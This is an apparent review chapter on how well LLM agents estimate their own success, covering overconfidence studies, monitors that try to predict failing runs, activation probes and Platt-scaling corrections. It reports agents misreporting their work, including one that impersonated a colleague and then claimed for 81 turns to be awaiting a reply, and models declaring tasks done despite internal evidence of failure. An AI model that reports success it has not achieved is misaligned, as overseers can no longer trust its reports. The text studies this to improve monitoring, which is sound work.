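In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave 499 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified to ten OpenAI and Claude models (counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning as two). Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, a limit that rarely constrained it. After every call, the agent estimated how likely it was to resolve the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

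All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Four models (GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning) ranked outcomes significantly better after submission than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the tasks they failed slowly rose toward the same level. But several of the models separated successful runs from failed ones significantly better after they had submitted their work and been told in a new prompt that tests would now check the repository. Little besides the question had changed, so part of the late decline may come from how agents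 are asked for their confidence during a run.

Kaddour and colleagues put the question to a separate copy of the model, which read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run and had the same read-only access as their reviewers. The table compares its average estimates with those made before and after the same runs.

| Model | Success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Review after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
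| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the runs went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". This brought average confidence closer to the actual success rate for GPT and Gemini, but Claude's fell too far, leaving it 10 points underconfident. Confidence was almost useless for distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, because the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). At the 75% mark, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.52 for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini, up from 0.49 for Gemini earlier. Gemini had only 22 successes, so its improvement could easily be due to chance.

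In the last two columns, Claude's average estimate that its runs would succeed rises from 17% at the 75% mark to 61% after they ended. A change in the evidence about success can't easily explain this rise. The earlier estimate came from a judge that had read an unfinished transcript, and the later one from a judge that saw a finished patch without the transcript, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on what the judge sees.

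The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the direction of drift. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which still had its earlier estimates in context, and told it that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates. The monitor in Kaddour and colleagues' study was reading another agent's work, and its prompt asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were "signs of confusion". A long debugging session nearly always contains such signs, even when it succeeds, so a monitor told to look for them will probably find more as the run continues. The tasks were also harder, and the models were different. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Using both prompts on the same runs would be an easy way to test the prompt's effect.

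Neither pattern is universal. In *Last Step Matters*, as described earlier, agents' confidence rose in runs that ended correctly and fell in the others.

### When a run starts to look like a failure

Both studies ran each task only once per model, so neither can give a within-task AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had repeated attempts but didn't ask the agents for estimates. Instead, they trained predictors on behaviour visible in the first few turns, such as message length, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools used.

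The signs appeared slowly in the Llama-3 runs and not at all in the Qwen runs. On 63,657 coding runs of at least ten turns by three Llama-3 models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, it stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. Giving the Llama predictor the same features as the Qwen predictor changed its scores by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain the difference.

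Failures were harder to predict for stronger models. Across 17 models on a benchmark with ten kinds of task, the correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The Llama family showed the same trend, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.64 for the smallest model and 0.57 for the largest. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. One plausible reason for the trend is that weak agents fail visibly, by repeating themselves or issuing broken commands, while strong agents more often competently carry out the wrong actions.

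Published monitors did no better when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested them within tasks. Their rebuilt version of Automata, the activity-based monitor mentioned earlier, had an AUROC of 0.806 on complete coding runs, close to the published 0.799, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507.

EarlyEval is a monitor designed to end failing runs early, with a reported accuracy of 89% to 97%. On the Qwen runs, its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when the score could only reflect task difficulty. The within-task AUROC of 14 variants was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Results on the Llama runs were slightly better, at 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps.

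A monitor can do much better if it can compare a run with other attempts at the same task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) generated 50 runs per task and encoded every action and observation as a vector with a text encoder. They trained a small network on one set of tasks and applied it to new ones. For each new run, it measures the distance to the average labelled success and the average labelled failure of that task, and predicts whichever outcome is closer. On complete runs, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across three models and three benchmarks.

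A variant of the network also worked partway through runs on two of the benchmarks. In simulated customer service, it predicted the outcome with at least 90% confidence before the end in 45% of runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. The figures for function calling were 37% and 90%. In simulated medical diagnosis, its predictions were close to chance. These results are compatible with the weak early signals that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found, because several exchanges provide much more evidence than the first one alone. The network needs labelled attempts at the same task, which someone fixing a new bug doesn't have.

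### How often agents notice their mistakes

An agent can lower its estimate of success at the right moment only if it notices that something has gone wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of coding, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. After a first mistake, agents solved the task 30.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged the mistake in their reasoning, according to language-model judges. When agents did notice, it was usually because an error message had just appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

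Noticing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering from it. On SWE-bench, agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests and error traces, which steer an agent back even if it never identifies the mistake. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the benchmarks differ in more than their feedback.

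These figures leave out the roughly 43% of failed runs in which no single mistake decided the outcome and the failure built up gradually.

Duan and colleagues found more recovery because they counted an error as fixed once its immediate effect was gone, even if the agent later failed the task. By that measure, agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Successful repairs typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though a few took dozens. The estimated chance of task success should therefore fall the longer an error stays unfixed.

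After an agent had fixed one error, it fixed 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Agents may have learned from their earlier repairs, but the same pattern could appear without any learning if some types of error are easier to fix.

Duan and colleagues could partly predict, when an agent made an error, whether it would fix it. They combined a language model's verdict with classifiers trained on past errors, and gave both up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. The combined predictions were correct for about 74% to 77% of errors, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct for an estimated 56% to 67%, based on counts inferred from their reported scores. The test compared errors from different tasks, so some of the gain may again come from recognising hard tasks.

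### Why a wrong assumption is harder to notice than a failed command

When a tool call fails, the error message usually arrives on the next turn. A wrong assumption produces no such message, and the commands that follow may all run without errors while doing the wrong thing.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to enter the repository. The move failed, but the command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory without seeing an error. At step 23, it tried to record its work and found that it was not in a repository.

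Failing agents typically show no visible sign of trouble until well after the error that decides the outcome. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the median run, the deciding error came at step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on course came by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause, at 30.7% of failures, ahead of missing knowledge at 24.0%.

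Bayes' rule shows why uneventful steps should do so little to reassure an agent:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | assumption true) / P(observation | assumption false)

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it is in the repository, so its odds are 9 to 1. If the command would print nothing whether or not the move worked, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should remain 90% sure. Asking for the repository's status would nearly settle the question, because the output would depend on whether the move worked. An agent that counts every step that shows no error as a little evidence of progress will grow more confident without learning anything. This could explain the upward drift in the Sonnet models, although Barkan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that explanation. It would also fit the earlier finding that search, which nearly always returns something, raises confidence in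 wrong answers.

An error message helps only if the agent reads it correctly. In another of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent had to create a shared directory and saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant that the program for running commands as administrator wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory under its home folder instead. It then checked the access rights there and found them correct, but it didn't test its assumption that it lacked permission to create the directory in the original location.

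Agents often have the evidence they need to notice their errors during a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. All the annotations came from one model. The sample also leaves out runs that agents rescued by using such evidence, so agents in general probably ignore it less often than the 88% figure suggests.

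An example from their introduction shows how long a false belief can last. An agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a repository was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to a signal in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. The real gap is probably smaller, because a response in a failed run counted only if it came before the point of no return, which often preceded the first signal. Successful runs have no such point, so agents had the whole run to respond.

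### Whether one error leads to another

Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. On SWE-bench, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because errors also cluster in hard tasks, and a step that continues in a wrong direction can count as a new error.

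The same rates imply that streaks of wrong steps are short, averaging 1.7 steps on SWE-bench and 2.4 on Terminal-Bench. An agent can therefore return to sensible-looking steps without fixing its earlier mistakes. In 84% of the failed runs on these two benchmarks, the last step looked correct on its own. An estimate of success based mainly on how well the latest steps went will be too high in such runs.

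Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect in a simpler setting, where they gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. The models still made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier mistakes, and the length of the context alone didn't account for this. Larger models were no less affected, but letting the models think before answering reduced the effect.

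Planting an error makes it possible to separate a model that can't correct a mistake from one that doesn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

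The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. A model with this average blind spot that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so they could often correct the error but didn't start to.

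These were short answers, mostly to maths problems, and the planted errors were often ones the model would not have made itself. When Tsui took errors models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing who appears to have made an error may therefore help much less with an agent's real mistakes. *ParaRecover* (2026) plants 14 types of error in records of agents' tool use, and separates errors from the previous round from those that have already spread through later rounds.

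The blind spot may help explain why Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet agents grew more confident while Kaddour and colleagues' monitors grew less confident. An agent's mistakes appear in its context as its own work, while a separate monitor receives them as another's work. But the monitors' lower confidence did little to identify the runs that failed, so using a separate monitor doesn't guarantee better judgment.

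A test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a monitor misses some failures because it lacks information about the task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. Given only the task's name, the model identified 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs. Adding the task's core requirements raised this to 28.8%. The gain was larger for failures caused by a false assumption, from 15% to 32%, and for those caused by a neglected requirement, from 3% to 22%. Failures caused by the environment, which tend to produce visible errors, rose only from 38% to 42%. The monitor rarely gave advance warning, flagging fewer than 9% of failures before the run became unrecoverable. A prompt that asks for an estimate late in a long run should therefore at least repeat the requirements.

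## Reading success from a model's internal activations

Monitors that use only an agent's messages and tool calls detect little about whether a particular run will fail, at least in the first few turns. Anyone who has the model's weights can also train a probe on its activations, which may contain information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Several experiments suggest that they do, but most don't separate signs that a run is going wrong from signs that the task is hard.

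### Building a probe

Inside a language model, every token has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The Action Representation Probe (ARP) of Mammen and colleagues turns these vectors into a success estimate for a whole run:

1. **Collect labelled runs.** The agents attempted 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, with up to ten turns each.
2. **Record activations at chosen tokens.** The researchers fed each saved run back through the same model and kept the final layer's vector at the last token of every action, just before the command executes. They left out the closing "submit" action so that the probe couldn't learn from how a run ends.
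3. **Reduce the dimensions.** They averaged the vectors over the run's actions, put all the components on the same scale and compressed the result to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which runs differ most.
4. **Fit a classifier.** A logistic model estimates the chance of success as σ(w · u + b), where u is the list of 64 numbers and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.
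5. **Recalibrate.** A second formula, σ(a · logit(p) + c), adjusts each estimate p to match past success rates. Because a can't be negative, this step can't reverse the ranking of two runs.
6. **Test on unseen tasks.** The researchers split the tasks into five groups, did all the fitting on four of them and predicted the fifth, then rotated the groups.

With 5,120 numbers per vector, a trained probe needs only about 330,000 multiplications per estimate, which take less than 0.05 milliseconds. But ARP averages over all of a run's actions, so its published scores are for estimates made after the last action and aren't evidence that it gives early warning.

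The choice of tokens in step 2 can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model's response would be harmful. Probes that pooled activations over many tokens had an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.72 for probes that used only the latest token. The latest-token estimates also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. These models weren't working as agents, but the result supports averaging over several actions, as ARP does.

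The table compares ARP's AUROCs with those of three other methods. The first uses the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. HTC uses 48 features that describe how those probabilities change over the run. LTD, the researchers' second activation-based method, measures how far the vectors move between reasoning, actions and feedback.

| Model | Tasks (success rate) | Token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
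| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Bash (33.5%) | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | SQL (71.3%) | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| | Python (51.0%) | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bash (30.3%) | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| | SQL (67.4%) | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| | Python (47.3%) | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Bash (22.5%) | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
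| | SQL (50.0%) | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| | Python (35.6%) | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

ARP ranked runs better than HTC in eight of the nine settings, with an AUROC about 0.06 higher on average. Its advantage doesn't show up in ECE. On DeepSeek's Python tasks, the token-probability method had an ECE of 0.002 and ARP had 0.040. But the token-probability method's Brier score was 0.230, about what a constant base-rate estimate would get, while ARP's was 0.179.

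The study doesn't compare activations with the agents' stated confidence. It therefore shows that activations predict success better than token probabilities do, but not that they contain information the agents would have left out if asked. It also has no baseline that uses only the task description, and each agent attempted each task only once.

### Evidence that activations contain more than the model states

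*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with models' stated confidence on maths problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the last token of the written solution had an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. The probe's advantage may be smaller for other models, since its AUROC on new problems was only 0.72 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

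Comparing a probe with a model's stated confidence favours the probe, because researchers fit the probe to labelled outcomes but give the model no such feedback on its stated numbers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a forecasting model's stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. Researchers could also use the same labelled outcomes to recalibrate the stated numbers, so the probe's advantage on those questions may have come from the labels.

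Some probes predict success before the model has written anything. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations at the last token of the prompt, using maths problems of which the model solved exactly half. The probes predicted whether a chain of thought would succeed with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, depending on the model and the problem set. BERT, a small text classifier given only the prompt, was 53.5% to 69.1% accurate and trailed the probe by 2 to 7 percentage points on each set.

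At that point the activations can only reflect the prompt, so the probe must be predicting which problems the model tends to solve. This estimate is useful before a run, but it doesn't necessarily involve self-knowledge, because BERT may be worse at reading maths than an 8-billion-parameter model. Probing a second large model for the first one's success would test this. In the question-answering experiments described earlier, models had no clear advantage in predicting themselves.

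In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agents' activations at the last token of each action. In TextCraft, a game in which the agent crafts items from recipes, the probes predicted eventual failure after one round with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. A classifier that used token probabilities, lengths and error messages was barely better than chance at that stage. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted failure poorly after one round (AUROC 0.59) but well after three (0.90). Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs early and save tokens.

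### When the record claims success and the screen doesn't

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can have information it doesn't act on. It studies decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a fixed list in a single pass. In one case, an agent had to turn on Wi-Fi. According to the agent's record, it had tapped the switch and completed the task, but the screen still showed Wi-Fi off. The decision model gave a 65% probability to declaring the task done, while a probe on layer 20 of the same model estimated the chance that the tap had worked at about zero.

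The researchers built matched versions of 1,235 such decision points on phones, in ALFWorld's simulated households and in WebShop. They varied whether the last step had worked and whether it was recorded as successful. When a failed step was recorded as successful, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases.

Every goal appears with the same mix of working and failed steps, so recognising hard goals doesn't help a probe. The table gives the AUROC for telling working steps from failed ones among cases recorded as successes, across three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

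| Setting | Model's own output | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

A simple text classifier also reached 1.00 in both settings, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The text can reveal the outcome, as when ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" after a failed action. The phone screens are a better test, because the text classifier reached only 0.59 over all the cases there, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes.

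Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then used the probe to veto decisions in live agents, while making 30% of actions in ALFWorld and WebShop fail without warning. Task success rose from 42.5% to 61.2% in ALFWorld and from 8.5% to 13.5% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, random vetoes at a similar rate reached 58.2%, because most of the vetoed steps had failed and retrying them was nearly always right. In WebShop, random vetoes lowered success to 4.5%, so the probe's choice of what to veto mattered there.

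The WebShop probe worked only when the researchers trained it on runs by the agent it would monitor. A version trained on the matched cases blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent's success rate fell to 2.5%. Training on a few hundred labelled states from the agent's own runs on other tasks fixed this.

These probes detect whether the last step worked, and the evidence for that was already in the model's input. So the study shows that a model can represent a failure internally and still act as if it hadn't happened, but it doesn't show that activations predict how an unfinished run will end.

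### A hard task or a failing run?

Mammen et al. and Afzal et al. used only one run per task, so their results cannot rule out that the probes mainly detect hard tasks. Both also had the model always pick its most probable token, which removes the randomness that would let attempts at the same task differ.

Ruan and colleagues ran each task repeatedly, eight times in TextCraft and four in WebShop. They kept all runs of a task on the same side of the training split, but reported only AUROC pooled across tasks. With equal numbers of runs on 100 TextCraft tasks, at most 1% of the success-failure pairs that AUROC compares come from the same task. Going from chance to perfect ranking within tasks would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.005, so a probe could score 0.86 without any information specific to the run. The comparison with the behavioural classifier doesn't show whether the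 probe had such information either, because that classifier didn't read the task description and the probed model did.

The best test so far uses runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), which studied what coding models represent about the programs they edit. The paper's probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. These scores are also pooled, and the code nearly always fails before the agent first edits it, so a probe could raise its score by detecting how far a run has progressed.

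Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied runs from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. They cut the runs after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, took the last token's activations at four layers, and trained a logistic probe to predict success for each combination of turn and layer. Among runs of the same task, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. Only one probe, for Qwen, was significantly better than chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUROC of 0.551.

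The probes failed to predict success, but they could identify the repository almost perfectly and recover the length of the run so far. When the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome, the same procedure found it with an AUROC of 1.00.

For Laguna, a baseline using only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at all four cut-offs. However, the baseline's within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503.

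Bulut found the same problem in reasoning models. He rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from a solution's first four tokens whether it will be correct, using 256 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within individual problems, measured on the 22 that had enough successes and failures, it was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance up to token 512.

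A probe trained across many problems may learn difficulty because difficulty is the easiest thing to learn, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training, which leaves only differences between attempts. The within-problem AUROC was still 0.490 at token 4, then rose to 0.556 at token 32 and was 0.52 to 0.54 later. When he trained a separate probe for each problem, three of the 22 showed a strong signal, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of those three, the failed solutions were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

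Yuan and colleagues provide the main opposing evidence. They generated five solutions for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For four models, wrong solutions scored higher by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, which would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores were normally distributed. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, right solutions scored higher, but the difference wasn't significant. These probes used activations from finished solutions, and the comparisons covered only 13 to 24 problems per model.

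The probe's results in choosing among solutions also suggest that the run-specific signal is weak. When Qwen2.5-3B attempted each problem 12 times, picking the attempt with the lowest error score gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for picking at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, picking by error score did slightly worse than picking at random.

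| Study | What the probe predicts | Runs per task | Within-task result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammen and colleagues | Success, from a complete run | 1 | Can't be measured |
| Afzal and colleagues | Success, before the first token | 1 | Can't be measured |
| Ruan and colleagues | Failure, from round one | 8 or 4 | Not reported |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Failure, after 1 to 10 turns | 10 | Average AUROC 0.51 |
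| Bulut | Correctness, from token 4 | 256 | AUROC 0.50 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Error, from a complete solution | 5 | AUROC roughly 0.54 to 0.69 for four models |

Within-task results are weakest early in a run and somewhat better at the end, as one would expect if attempts start alike and diverge as mistakes happen. Qwen's median run in Silva and colleagues' data had 39 steps, so ten turns is about a quarter of a typical run. On complete runs in the same data, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656 from visible behaviour alone. A probe that averages over a complete run, like ARP, might do at least as well. Testing this on these repeated runs would need to compare the probe with the behavioural score as well as with chance.

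All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Users of hosted models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can't normally see the activations, so only the companies that run these models can check whether the results carry over.

### Why the stated number could differ

Even if a model's activations contain information about its success, the model may use little of it when stating its confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied how two 3-billion-parameter models produce their stated confidence. Each model answered factual questions and then gave its confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and left every other token unchanged. They measured the model's preference for high numbers as the average score it gave to six high values, such as 90, minus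 the average for six low ones.

They focused on cases where inserting the truth sharply lowered this preference, and traced the change to specific connections in the network. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Mostly the same components were responsible on all three question sets. Further tests indicated that these components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

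Shifting the activity of ten of these components lowered the ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. This is strong evidence that the components help set the model's stated confidence, but weaker evidence that they were obscuring knowledge the model already had. A slightly gentler shift gave a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The stronger shift therefore seems to have moved stated confidence towards the base rate and made it somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

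Other work suggests that stated confidence involves some evaluation of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) intervened on models with up to 27 billion parameters to trace when the confidence forms. The model gathers information from the tokens of its answer, stores a result at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a number. The stored result explains much of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explain. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao, He and colleagues if the model evaluates its answer and a separate mechanism raises the number.

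If agents work the same way, an estimate after a run might depend mostly on the final message and very little on a failed command 30 turns earlier. Nobody has shown this for agents, but it would be consistent with the behavior of the reviewers who approved plausible patches. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes something similar in chains of reasoning. Probes could detect that a model was computing from corrupted input, but its stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

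The geometry of the activations is also consistent with separate processes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in activation space that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The two are nearly perpendicular, so moving along one barely changes the reading on the other. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result shows a lack of connection, not that the model suppresses information about its accuracy.

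In the decision models, information about the screen seems to reach the decision first, and the agent's record then outweighs it late in the computation. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues copied activations between matched cases, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in the decision each copy restored. On phones, copying at layer 24 of 32 restored 60% of the effect of the screen but only 25% of the effect of the false claim. By layer 30, copying restored 62% of the claim's effect.

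Once fine-tuned on matched phone-task cases, one of these models stopped after 47% of falsely claimed successes, down from 91%, and its own output detected failure better than the original probe. The improvement didn't carry over to ALFWorld or WebShop until the training included cases from them.

### What a causal test would need

A probe alone can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, so Yuan and colleagues also changed the activations in ways that should remove errors. Pushing the activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and blending in activations from a correct solution reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero in one version. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

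That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. An edit that ruins the output is too crude to reveal what the signal normally does. The experiments also tested whether the signal could repair the reasoning. That is a separate question from whether the model uses the signal when asked for its confidence, which matters more for calibration.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects when it estimates its own success, an experimenter could compare a successful and a failed run of the same task by the same agent, using a probe that can tell such runs apart. The experimenter would ask for a success estimate at the same point in both runs, then change only the component of the failed run's activations along the probe's direction, setting it to its value in the successful run. If the model uses this information, its estimate should rise, and the reverse change should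 lower the estimate for the successful run. Changes of the same size in random directions, and in directions that encode run length, should have much less effect. Removing the component from many runs should also make the stated estimates worse at ranking successes above failures.

The result would affect how to correct overconfidence. If the stated estimate rises and falls with the signal but is consistently too high, a formula fitted to past outcomes may be enough to correct it. If the estimate is unrelated to the signal, the options are to use the probe's estimate directly or to train the model to report it.

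## Correcting estimates without retraining the agent

If an agent succeeds in 40% of the runs it rates at 90%, a user can treat its 90% estimates as 40%. The simplest corrections use a formula to convert estimates in this way. Others add information that the estimate lacks, taken from token probabilities, doubts the agent expresses, or repeated runs.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling replaces each estimate p with

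p' = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log odds back into a probability. The constants a and b come from past runs with known outcomes. The fit picks the values that make those outcomes most probable.

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −1.5. A stated probability of 0.9 has log odds of 2.20, so its corrected log odds are 0.5 × 2.20 − 1.5 = −0.40, which is a probability of 0.40. The same formula turns 0.99 into 0.69, 0.7 into 0.25 and 0.5 into 0.18.

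With the best-fitting b, the average corrected estimate exactly equals the base rate of the fitted runs, which removes the estimates' overall overconfidence. If a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order, including ties, so AUROC doesn't change. If the original estimates carry no information, a is near zero and every corrected estimate is close to the base rate.

Calibration can start from a raw score that isn't a probability. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how much a robot's situation differs from past successes, then uses a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert that score into a probability of success.

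The method fails when a model's estimates are bunched together. If a model gives 99% for every task, as Gemini 3 Pro nearly did before its runs, the best formula returns the model's overall success rate for every task. An estimate of exactly 100% has infinite log odds, so anyone fitting the formula has to cap it first. The choice of cap affects the fit because 99% and 99.9% are further apart in log odds than 50% and 90%.

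Temperature scaling, a common variant of Platt scaling, omits the intercept b. It can lower an estimate of 0.9 towards 0.5 but not below 0.5, so it can't correct an agent that succeeds in 40% of the runs it rates at 0.9. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tested several such corrections on ordinary model answers and found Platt scaling consistently did best.

### When to refit the formula

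A new model or a new mix of tasks can make the old formula wrong. Suppose the base rate rises from 30% to 60%, but successful runs still get the same spread of estimates as before, and so do failed ones. By Bayes' rule, a stays the same and b rises by the change in the log odds of the base rate:

logit(0.6) − logit(0.3) ≈ 1.25

The new b is −0.25, so a stated confidence of 0.9 now corresponds to a 0.70 probability of success. The old formula would still give 0.40. This shortcut requires only the new base rate, but a new model usually states confidence differently too, which calls for a full refit.

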